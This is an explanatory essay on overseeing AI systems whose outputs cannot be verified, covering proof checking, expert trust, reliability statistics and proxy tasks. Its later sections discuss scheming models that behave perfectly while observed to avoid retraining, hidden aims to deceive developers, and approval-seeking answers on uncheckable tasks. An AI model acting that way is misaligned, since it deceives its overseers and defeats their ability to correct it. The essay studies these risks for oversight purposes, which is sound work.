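# Overseeing AI when its outputs cannot be checked

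## When an AI's output cannot be checked

Overseeing AI systems means deciding when to rely on their outputs. Most oversight is done by direct verification, which means establishing that an output is right by examining the output itself, with acceptable time and expense and before it can cause harm. For example, a programmer runs tests on generated code, and a lawyer looks up the cases cited in a drafted brief. The overseer (the person, group or procedure that decides whether to rely on an output) does not need to judge the system to do this, because even an unreliable system can produce a sound brief.

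An AI's output is uncheckable when no available person or procedure can verify it directly. Such outputs were mostly a theoretical worry while AI systems did work that people could do just as well themselves. By the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI model was producing proofs on open mathematical problems faster than mathematicians could read them. There were also plans to give AI agents a growing share of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as a leading proposal for making far more capable systems safe.

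### Four obstacles to checking

Sometimes an output can be checked, but only with a lot of work. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the strict sense that mathematicians require. Five outside physicists assessed the proof and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had about a million lines of computer code to match against the problem, and a 1,147-page written proof that they "do not claim to fully understand".

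In other cases, people can check an AI's output only after acting on it. Suppose an AI proposes a new way of training a company's largest models. The essay *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* points out that researchers cannot wait for the next big training run to learn whether a technique improves the result, so they use quicker measurements, which can mislead them. Only the big training run shows whether the technique works, and by the time it ends, the company has spent the money and the new model exists.

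Some AI outputs cannot be checked even after people act on them. An AI might advise a government to give up territory in a border dispute, warning that refusing would bring war. If the government follows the advice and there is no war, nobody can observe what would have happened had it refused, so nobody will learn whether the advice was right or the government gave up the territory for nothing.

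Finally, experts may disagree about what a right answer would be. The Yang–Mills proof is again an example. Peter Woit, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, denies that it is the result OpenAI announced. The official statement of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes existence proofs by compactness, which argue that a series of approximations must have some limit, unless the prover also establishes properties of that limit. Woit thinks OpenAI's proof is of this excluded kind. But Jaffe sits on the committee of five, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". The committee's statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), concedes that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak, but adds that the submission passed the stronger tests the committee then wrote. Running the code again would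 not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the problem requires. Such disagreements are normal in philosophy and futurism. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, groups these fields as "conceptual research", where people have neither experiments nor formal proof, and he thinks humanity's record of reaching consensus in them is much weaker than in the sciences.

From here on, an output is "uncheckable" if people can find out whether it is right only after acting on it, if they can never find out, or if experts disagree about the standard for judging it. An output that can be checked with enough time and money is checkable unless the check is infeasible, for example because too few people can do the work or because they would finish long after the decision is due.

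### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has stronger methods of checking than almost any other field, but even there, how thoroughly results can be checked varies widely. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many of the proofs also came in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to the repository's count, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA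 entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

For those results, the model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and the Lean program accepts or rejects it. If the code leaves no gaps in the proof and adds no axioms of its own, acceptance establishes that the theorem is true as coded. Anyone can run the check without trusting OpenAI.

Readers depend on specialists to check the other 58%. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". One day after the October release, it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had broken an argument in one of them and the construction that two others relied on. The company revised fourteen more, repairing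 some proofs and correcting some claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Both numbers count only what somebody had noticed within days, and few people had looked, so neither is an error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his own field; seven struck him as relevant, and one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the 722 to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, but he cannot say which.

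A Lean proof also does not show that the written argument it was translated from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original expression equals 1 but the factorised form equals −1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to turn the argument into Lean. It replaced the wrong factors with the correct ones, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof that compiled.

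The same team found mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest Lean theorem requires five and so proves something weaker. The team takes no position on whether the paper is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So even after a formal check, people must still judge whether the coded theorem is the one announced and whether the written proof matches the code. Douglas and colleagues found the first question harder to answer than whether the proof is valid, "which a computer settles".

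### Whether checking is easier than producing

If checking is nearly always much easier than producing, uncheckable outputs will be rare, and people will be able to supervise systems far more capable than they are. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, relied on the argument that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. For example, a spectator can see who won a match without being able to play at that level, a buyer can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, and a peer reviewer spends hours on a paper that took months to produce.

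Computer science gives a precise account of the difference between finding an answer and checking it. The class of problems called NP contains those whose "yes" answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly. Formally, there is a fast procedure V such that x is a yes-instance exactly when some certificate w, not much longer than x, makes V(x, w) accept. For example, consider whether 8,051 has a factor other than 1 and itself. Finding one takes some searching, but given the certificate w = 83, a single division confirms the answer, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Most computer scientists believe that for some NP problems, finding a certificate is inherently far harder than checking it, but nobody has proved this. The open question is known as the P versus NP problem.

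John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the appeal to NP is close to circular. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the appeal shows only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. As a counterexample, he noted that it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually halts, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied that the intuition comes from ordinary experience, not complexity theory. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and catching a fraud can take a fraction of the effort that went into it.

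Experience supports both sides, though. Wentworth's favourite counterexample was the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows indoor air out of the window, which draws warm air in through every gap in the house. Buyers give it excellent reviews because they feel the cold air in front of it and never measure its effect on the rest of the house. (Christiano thought the loss of efficiency was smaller than Wentworth did.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the argument furthest in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that if people can trace all the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI is weaker than they are in that domain, so they will be unable to check any plan powerful enough to matter.

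Both sides are partly right, but neither argument covers the cases that trouble an overseer most. Checking an answer can be easier than producing it and still be too hard for the overseer. Checking the Yang–Mills proof was surely easier than finding it, yet it took five eminent physicists, who accepted a theorem whose written proof they do not fully understand. Wentworth's example is also limited, because it concerns arbitrary programs. Someone who writes a program can often write it so that it plainly halts, or attach a proof that it does. An overseer could similarly require an AI to give answers in checkable form or not at all, but this works only where a checkable form exists.

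Forecasts and claims about strategy or safety often cannot be fully checked, because of their logical form. Nothing available today can confirm a forecast about a single event before it happens. A strategy is sure to win only if it has an answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that, so a full check has to cover replies that nobody has thought of. A model is safe only if it does no serious harm in any situation it will meet. A single harmful case disproves this and can be easy to check, but no list of harmless cases proves it.

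*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that this doesn't make safety research fundamentally different from other research. Judging the worth of research is hard in every field, and the only dependable method is to wait some years and see what comes of it. The essay argues that a paper on AI safety is no harder to check for technical errors than any other paper, and that one can see whether it opened a new line of work. The only exceptionally hard step is judging whether the work makes it safe to build a system far more capable than people. That seems right, and it is good news for anyone training AI researchers. It is less help to an overseer who has to decide whether to approve a model, because her decision depends on that last step.

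### Laypeople and experts

People have long acted on claims they cannot check. A patient takes a drug on a doctor's word, and the doctor trusts trial statistics that someone else produced. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is often rational. Suppose an expert has good reasons for believing a claim, and a layperson has good reasons for believing that the expert has them. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, so they are not evidence for the claim in the way the expert's data are, and she might not understand those data if she saw them. Hardwig held that she can still be rational in believing the claim, and more rational than if she insisted on working it out alone and got it wrong.

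Hardwig added that experts are in the same position towards one another. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or vouched for every part of it. If knowledge required each believer to hold the evidence personally, nobody knew the experiment's result. He thought it more sensible to say that people can know something through others.

This justifies trusting an expert whom one has reason to think reliable, but it doesn't explain how an outsider could get such a reason. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considered this question for a novice facing two experts who contradict each other. He identified five sources of evidence that the novice might use.

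A layperson judging between two experts can listen to their arguments for their own views and against each other's. Even if she can't assess the premises, she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps repeating himself, though Goldman warned that a smooth manner may not reflect expertise. She can also ask how many other experts agree with each, and look at how third parties rate their expertise, including through degrees and professional standing. Finally, she can look for interests and biases, such as who pays them, and examine their track records.

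Goldman was wary of counting heads. Suppose expert X asserts a hypothesis H and then Y asserts it too. How much Y adds depends on the ratio

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false).

If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is also 1. Y's agreement then gives the novice no new evidence, and neither would the agreement of a thousand such disciples.

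Goldman trusted track records more, but relying on them seems circular, because a novice who could not judge an expert's past claims could not tell whether the expert was right. He answered with the example of an astronomer who predicts a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. The prediction is esoteric today, meaning that a layperson cannot assess it, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. An expert who has been right about many such predictions has given laypeople a reason to believe the next one. Repairs and medical treatments can work the same way, since the owner of a broken machine can tell whether it runs again without knowing why.

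Goldman's eclipse example only covers questions whose answers become known later. It doesn't help the government that made the concession and will never learn what would have happened if it had refused, or help with questions where equally qualified experts would disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Goldman's other sources of evidence are also weaker when the expert is an AI. Training on human approval rewards answers that look right to human judges, as Bowkis and colleagues stress, so a persuasive argument from an AI is weaker evidence than one from a person who had no such training. Two models trained on much the same data may be more like a guru and a disciple than two independent experts, so their agreement may add little evidence.

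### The successor question, and what remains

These difficulties combine when a company must decide whether to deploy a new AI model and the only adequate analysis of its safety comes from the current model, which reports that its successor is safe. The company's researchers can follow parts of the analysis, but not enough to tell whether the conclusion holds. They cannot find out by trying the new model, because if the report is wrong, the first clear sign could be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain of such decisions, in which each generation of agents helps to produce the safety assessment for the next.

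An overseer in this position has five options. She can rely on the reporting model's track record, meaning its past outputs that somebody later checked. She can supervise how it works, approving or rewarding its steps before anyone knows their results. She can defer to other AI systems, acting on their judgement of the report without independently checking that judgement. She can limit the damage a wrong report could cause by placing restrictions on the new model that are meant to hold whether or not the report is right. Or she can decline to act on the report and keep the new model out of use.

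## What a record of past successes can prove

An overseer who cannot check an AI's latest output may still know how its earlier ones turned out. Goldman trusted such records more than most other evidence about experts. An AI can build a record faster than any person because it may do thousands of similar tasks in a day. In the best case, somebody has eventually checked every past output, and future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones, so each kind of task turns up as often as before. Even then, a long run of successes supports weaker claims than one might expect.

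### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails on each task with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened on the other tasks. Its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An overseer who wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse can ask how long a clean record must be before such a system would achieve it only 5% of the time. She sets

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

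with p = 0.001, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2. So she needs 2,995 tasks in a row without a failure. If the record contains a single failure, she needs about 4,740 tasks to make the same claim.

Under the statistical rule of three, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Three hundred such trials rule out rates above 1%, and it takes three million to rule out rates above one in a million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 that contains the same numbers. At its strictest level, the table requires 300,000 demands (occasions on which the system has to act) without a failure for 95% confidence, and 460,000 for 99%.

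"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being good. If a company tests a thousand systems that all fail at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about fifty will pass, even though they are no better than the rest.

### The chance of another clean run

To get a probability that this particular system will succeed, the overseer has to say what she believed before she saw the record. Bayesian statistics calls this starting belief a prior. A simple choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes, her belief about p has the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, which piles up near zero. Averaging (1 − p)^m over that density gives the chance of m further successes:

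(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Suppose an AI succeeds at a fixed but unknown rate, and every rate is equally likely before we see any results. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next task succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99.9% after 1,000 successes. The probability that the next n tasks all succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), so the chance of another 1,000 successes in a row is only about 50%.

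The uniform prior and the rule of three agree closely. After 2,995 successes, the Bayesian overseer thinks it 95% likely that p is below 0.001. The same record gives her much less assurance about many future tasks than about one. A company that plans to give a model a million tasks needs a record of about a million successes for even odds that nothing goes wrong. This hardly matters for customer emails, because the company can tolerate a few bad ones.

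The uncertainty that remains after a run of successes matters more when a single error is intolerable, and in those cases the records are usually short. Suppose models had assessed the safety of their successors ten times, and each assessment had later proved right. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next assessment an 11/12 chance of being right, which leaves about an 8% chance that it is wrong.

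### Ultra-high reliability

Reliability engineers faced this problem when computers took over the controls of aircraft. The most quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could know that a program met the requirement.

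Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer who started out ignorant of its reliability, the chance that it runs for t more hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. To get even odds of another billion hours, engineers would have to watch the program run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on a single machine.

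A confident prior does not solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini imagined an engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has even odds of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their worked cases, the engineer has to believe before the test that the chance is 46%, so the test adds almost nothing. Good development methods, formal proofs and redundant versions written by separate teams each helped somewhat, they found, but even together fell well short of the strictest requirements. They concluded that engineers might build a system that reliable, but could not know they had done so until it had been in use for a very long time.

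In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after twenty years and found their basic message still valid. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, on the dependability engineers can show. The limit, they said, depends on the system and the evidence. Cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, but conclusions from longer tests depend more on the test equipment and on the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was right.

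If an oracle misses a share m of all failures, n clean results bound only the rate of failures it can catch, so the rule of three's upper bound on the total failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − m)). An oracle that misses half of all failures at random therefore doubles the number of trials needed for the same bound. If it always misses some kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal that kind. This is a serious worry for a record of AI outputs, since whoever compiled it may also have had trouble judging them.

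### Allowing for a system with no fault

In 2011 the two engineers also said that they would now give more weight to evidence that a program is perfect. The calculations above assume that every system has some failure rate above zero, however small. But a short program can simply be correct, in which case it never fails. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed a theory of certification based on this possibility. Their formula is

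P(survive n) = P(no fault) + (1 − P(no fault))(1 − p)^n,

where p is now the chance of failure on each task if the system does have a fault. Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so the chance of survival never falls below P(no fault).

For example, suppose a system has a 90% chance of having no fault, and a fault would make it fail each task with probability p = 0.001. The system then has a 93.7% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure and a 90.0% chance of completing 10,000. If it certainly had the fault, those chances would be 36.8% and less than 1 in 20,000. A record of 3,000 successes and no failures would also raise the probability of no fault from 90% to 99.5%, because a faulty system would get that far only about 5% of the time.

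In practice nobody knows p. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) deals with this by finding the value of p that makes the prediction worst. If p is large, even a short record would have exposed the fault, and if p is tiny, the fault hardly matters, so the worst value lies somewhere in between. When the future run is as long as the record, the minimum chance of surviving it is 2√π/(1 + √π), where π is the prior probability of no fault. This is 83% for π = 0.5 and 97% for π = 0.9, both far better than the 50% that the uniform prior gives. At π = 1/9 the minimum drops to 50%, and for smaller π it is lower still.

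That last result shows that the uniform prior is less cautious than it looks, and Strigini and Povyakalo call its pessimism deceptive. The prior implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average, so a handful of successes rules out most of the faulty systems it allows for. A fault that appears once in several thousand tasks is more dangerous, but the uniform prior gives such faults very little weight.

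The aircraft industry seems to rely on something like this argument. An airliner might make 1,000 test flights before certification, but the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. No test programme could cover that many. But Rushby and colleagues point out that regulators need confidence only in the first months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then add to the record that supports the next period, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar scheme for releasing self-driving cars in stages. AI companies could release models this way too, provided that an early failure does limited harm.

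A single failure invalidates the argument, because the probability that the product has no faults drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage because it matches engineering practice. When a product with a reputation for perfection fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the cause, and the repaired version is a new product with a new prior.

### Whether a neural network could have no fault

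The argument depends on where a figure like 90% comes from. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest it could come from a history of similar products, made by the same organisation in the same way, that turned out to have no faults, or from a verification process known to catch nearly all faults before release. They had simple safety-critical products in mind and admitted that few organisations had collected the necessary data.

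The developers of a trained neural network did not write its behaviour line by line, so they cannot compare its code with a specification as they could for a reactor's shutdown program. Earlier models from the same companies have also all made mistakes, which is evidence that a new model will not be perfect either.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, provides more direct evidence. The researchers asked models how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and sampled many answers to each prompt. A model that nearly always refused a prompt would occasionally give useful instructions. For many prompts, the chance of a harmful answer was below 1% but above zero. A language model picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so one safe answer does not show that the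 next will be safe. For failures of this kind, the prior probability that a model has no fault should be close to zero.

One way to rescue the argument is to claim that the failure rate is too low to matter in practice, which Strigini and Povyakalo call "quasi-fault-freeness". This is more believable, but the floor in the formula now falls as the system is used. A system that fails on average once in a million tasks has only a 37% chance of completing a million tasks without a failure, and a popular chatbot handles that many very quickly.

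The fault can also be defined more narrowly. Having a hidden aim to deceive its developers may be a property of the whole model, and it is reasonable to estimate the probability that a model has no such aim. But a clean record cannot raise that probability much, because a model that behaves well only while observed would have the same record as an honest one. The evidence has to come from somewhere else. The no-fault argument therefore works well for small programs but gives little reason to trust large networks.

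### Trials that are not independent

The derivations also assume that trials are independent. Tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) show that this can be far from true. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a cheap model tried each of a set of airline customer-service tasks five times and succeeded on 29.6% of attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have got all five right on about 0.2% of tasks, but it did so on 8.0%. Some tasks were much easier for it than others.

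An overseer who counts repeated attempts as separate trials will overstate the evidence. Suppose a model attempts each of 300 tasks ten times without failing, and success depends only on the task. The 3,000 attempts then provide only as much evidence as 300 independent trials, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Trying each task only once can mislead, because a success may not repeat. *FIRE* (2026) gave each model two identical attempts at 87 command-line tasks, and each model passed between 16 and 19 of them on exactly one attempt. Steps within a single attempt also depend on one another. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that an agent bases each step on what came before, so fifty successful steps in one long task are closer to one trial than to fifty.

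Daniels and Tudor think that engineers should not apply these statistics to most software. They describe a program that works 65,535 times and fails on the next because its counter wraps round to zero. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. The usual defence of applying the statistics, which they quote from Peter Ladkin and Littlewood, is that a program may fail predictably on certain inputs, but nobody knows when those inputs will arrive, so it makes sense to treat failures as random.

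The defence is sound when tests draw their inputs at random from the conditions of real use. It fails for the counter and the leap day because a test that ends too early never reaches the trigger. Running many copies for a short time has the same problem. Daniels and Tudor note that a million copies running for one hour each give no assurance that any of them would last two hours. Similarly, a million short conversations would be poor evidence about an AI agent that works for a month and relies on its own accumulated notes.

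### When the model is replaced

A record of past successes applies to the version of the software that produced it. Daniels and Tudor say that after any change to the software, the record must start again from zero, unless engineers can justify carrying the old data over. This is strict, but a change meant as an improvement can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much harm a bad fix might do. AI companies often replace their leading models within months, so they may retire a model at about the time its record becomes useful.

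Ignoring the old record entirely seems wasteful if the new system is probably better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much credit it deserves. Let p_A be the old system's failure probability, and let c be the overseer's confidence that the new system is no worse. With probability c, the new system fails at most as often as the old one. Otherwise, nothing she has assumed stops it from failing every time. Its expected failure probability could therefore be as high as

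c·p_A + (1 − c)·1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c.

If the old system failed once in 1,000 tasks and she is 90% confident in the new one, the worst-case failure rate is 10.1%. With 99% confidence it is still 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. Almost all of this risk comes from her doubt about the new system, so a longer record for the old system would barely change it. Testing the new system would help much more.

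Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's estimated reliability as the prior for the new one. After a round of successful tests, this prior gives an over-optimistic estimate of the new system's reliability, even when the overseer is certain that the new system is better.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give a less extreme example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. A self-driving car has driven safely through the winter, and its assessor is 90% confident that summer conditions are no worse. The assessor also starts with 80% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios in either season. On these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor would be 84.4% confident that the summer failure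 rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to about 89.9%, and further winter driving barely increases it.

The car itself stays the same in this example. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list software updates and retraining among the changes that cast doubt on old evidence, but they leave changes to the system for future work. An AI company has no obvious reason to expect a better exchange rate than their figure of about eight to one. A new model is usually more capable than the one it replaces and may fail in ways the old one could not.

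When a company has to judge a new model on the current model's advice, the new model has no record of use, and the current model has probably never assessed a successor, since its predecessors made the earlier assessments. If so, n = 0 for that task, and a uniform prior gives the current model a one-half probability of success. It may have done plenty of other analysis well, but to count that as evidence, the company needs a reason to think the success carries over to assessing a successor.

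### Failures missing from the record

Unlike the records considered so far, real ones often leave out failures, sometimes because people score only the outputs they can judge. Even if all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts were correct, we would not know the model's success rate on the roughly 4,000 problems in the evaluation. Unscored outputs can matter more than the scored ones. If nobody can judge 60 of 3,000 outputs and the other 2,940 are perfect, the failure rate in that batch could still be as high as 2%, compared with the upper bound of 0.1% that the rule of three gives for 3,000 clean trials.

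Other failures do not appear in the logs. In the airline tests, *Reason Less, Verify More* found that agents could break the company's policy without triggering any error, so an operator reading the logs could not tell which runs had gone wrong. Even when failures are logged, the records may lack necessary detail. A safety monitor in a self-driving car can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. Salako and Muhammad showed that if the logs count these failures without recording their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be conservative.

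When a monitor brakes a car and nothing bad follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. To judge that, somebody has to work out what the car would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on a model of the traffic. Advice that is supposed to have averted a disaster is hard to score for the same reason.

The most dangerous failures may be too rare to appear in the record. Suppose one task in a million gives an AI an opportunity to cause a catastrophe. A record of 3,000 tasks has a 99.7% chance of containing no such opportunity, so it would probably be clean even if the AI took every opportunity it got. Ordinary software has faults that are rarer still. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

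Jones and colleagues used a small set of test prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. They estimated each prompt's probability p of producing the harmful output, rather than marking it pass or fail, and converted p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it to make the prediction. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

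This method improves on the rule of three, which doesn't account for near misses. A company can use it to anticipate a danger that has not yet appeared in testing. But the researchers assumed that the prompts in use would resemble those in the test, and they checked forecasts only for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set contained. They also knew what a harmful answer looked like. A recipe for chlorine gas, for example, would mention bleach. An overseer with a single report on a new model's safety has no such keyword to search for and no set of near misses to fit a line to.

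## Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones

A company that asks its current model whether the next one is safe may have no record of how often such answers were right, but it can test the model on related tasks. These could include finding planted bugs, predicting another model's score on an honesty test, or reviewing experiments with known flaws. A checkable task that stands in for an uncheckable one is a proxy task, and the uncheckable one is the true task.

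To get from good results on proxy tasks to trust in the model's safety report, the company has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The model does well on the proxy tasks.
2. The proxy tasks and the true task call for the same abilities and motives.
3. The model behaves the same way on both.
4. So the model will do well on the true task.

Driving examiners rely on a similar argument when they use a short drive on quiet streets to judge how someone will drive for years afterward. A road authority can compare test results with accident records and change the test if it predicts accidents badly, but uncheckable tasks have no equivalent records.

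Any of the three premises can be false while the other two are true. Graders may have missed errors in the proxy tasks. A model may predict the results of honesty tests well but be unable to judge reliably whether those tests measure honesty. Or it may have the skills but use them well only when it expects someone to check.

### Validating a proxy

Bowkis and colleagues give an example from alignment research. The true task is to design an experiment that shows whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks look alike, and a model that learns to predict the results may have to learn what makes models honest or dishonest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model could predict every result correctly and learn only how models behave on those tests.

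To find out how good a proxy is, researchers would want to estimate

P(success on the true task | success on the proxy).

If people could score a thousand cases on both the checkable proxy task and the true task, they could count how often success on the first came with success on the second. When nobody can score the true task, the proxy results are compatible with any rate from 0 to 1. If people could score the true task often enough to estimate this rate, they could train and test the model on it directly, and would need the proxy only to save money.

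Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers might come to understand generalisation (how training on some tasks shapes behaviour on others) well enough to predict it without scoring the true task. Or they might get better at judging the true task, for example by breaking it into parts that people can check. A proxy that works during training must also keep working once the model is in use, but this worries Bowkis and colleagues less because developers can continue training on data from real use.

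Some people expect skill on checkable tasks to carry over to uncheckable ones without special effort, as companies train models on more kinds of checkable tasks. Models already write well, although writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues think this is weak evidence. Developers can train models on human ratings of prose, which explains the skill better than transfer from mathematics or code does. Those ratings are useful because people can usually tell good prose from bad, but people cannot judge a safety report as reliably.

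### Three explanations for a perfect record

Suppose that before any testing, the company gives the model a 90% chance of being competent and honest, a 5% chance of being incompetent and failing one task in ten, and a 5% chance of scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In this example, a scheming model is as capable as an honest one and behaves perfectly while observed, because a visible failure might lead the company to retrain it.

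The model then completes 100 proxy tasks without a failure. An honest model and a scheming one would both be certain to do this, while an incompetent one would manage it with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the record, and rescaling so that the results add up to 100%, gives:

| Hypothesis | Before testing | Chance of 100 successes | After testing |
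|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1 | 94.7% |
| Incompetent | 5% | 0.000027 | 0.00014% |
| Scheming | 5% | 1 | 5.3% |

The tests have almost ruled out incompetence, but scheming has become slightly more likely, because it takes a share of the probability that incompetence lost. A million more successes would leave it at 5.3%. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(honest | record) / P(scheming | record) = [P(record | honest) / P(record | scheming)] × [P(honest) / P(scheming)].

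Both hypotheses predict the record equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The odds of honesty against scheming therefore stay at 18 to 1, no matter how long the record gets.

Suppose an incompetent model would get the safety report wrong one time in ten, and a scheming model would always make it misleading. The chance of a bad report is 5.5% before the tests and still 5.3% after 100 successes, because nearly all of the risk comes from scheming, which the tests cannot detect.

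The 5% starting probability of scheming is invented, and an overseer who starts at 0.1% will still be at about 0.1% after seeing the model's record. That overseer can reasonably trust the model because they already thought scheming very unlikely, not because of the record.

A model that isn't scheming can also succeed on every checkable task and still answer the uncheckable one badly. Training on human approval might produce a model that aims for whatever its reviewers will accept. Such a model would give right answers on checkable tasks, where reviewers accept nothing else, but on uncheckable tasks it would give whatever answers seem convincing. Its success on checkable tasks therefore can't distinguish it from an honest model. Bowkis and colleagues mostly worry about errors of this kind, and assume for the sake of argument that no model is scheming.

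Tests do become informative if a scheming model sometimes mistakes them for real use and misbehaves. Suppose this happens in 1% of tests. The model would then pass 300 tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so passing all 300 would lower the estimated probability that it is scheming from 5.3% to about 0.3%. The value of these tests therefore depends heavily on how well models can recognise them.

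### Experiments on transfer

Researchers can study transfer by treating a checkable task as if it were uncheckable. They withhold the correct answers during training, then use them to score the result. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, then at OpenAI, did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A weak model stood in for the human overseer, and a strong model for a future system that knows more than the people training it.

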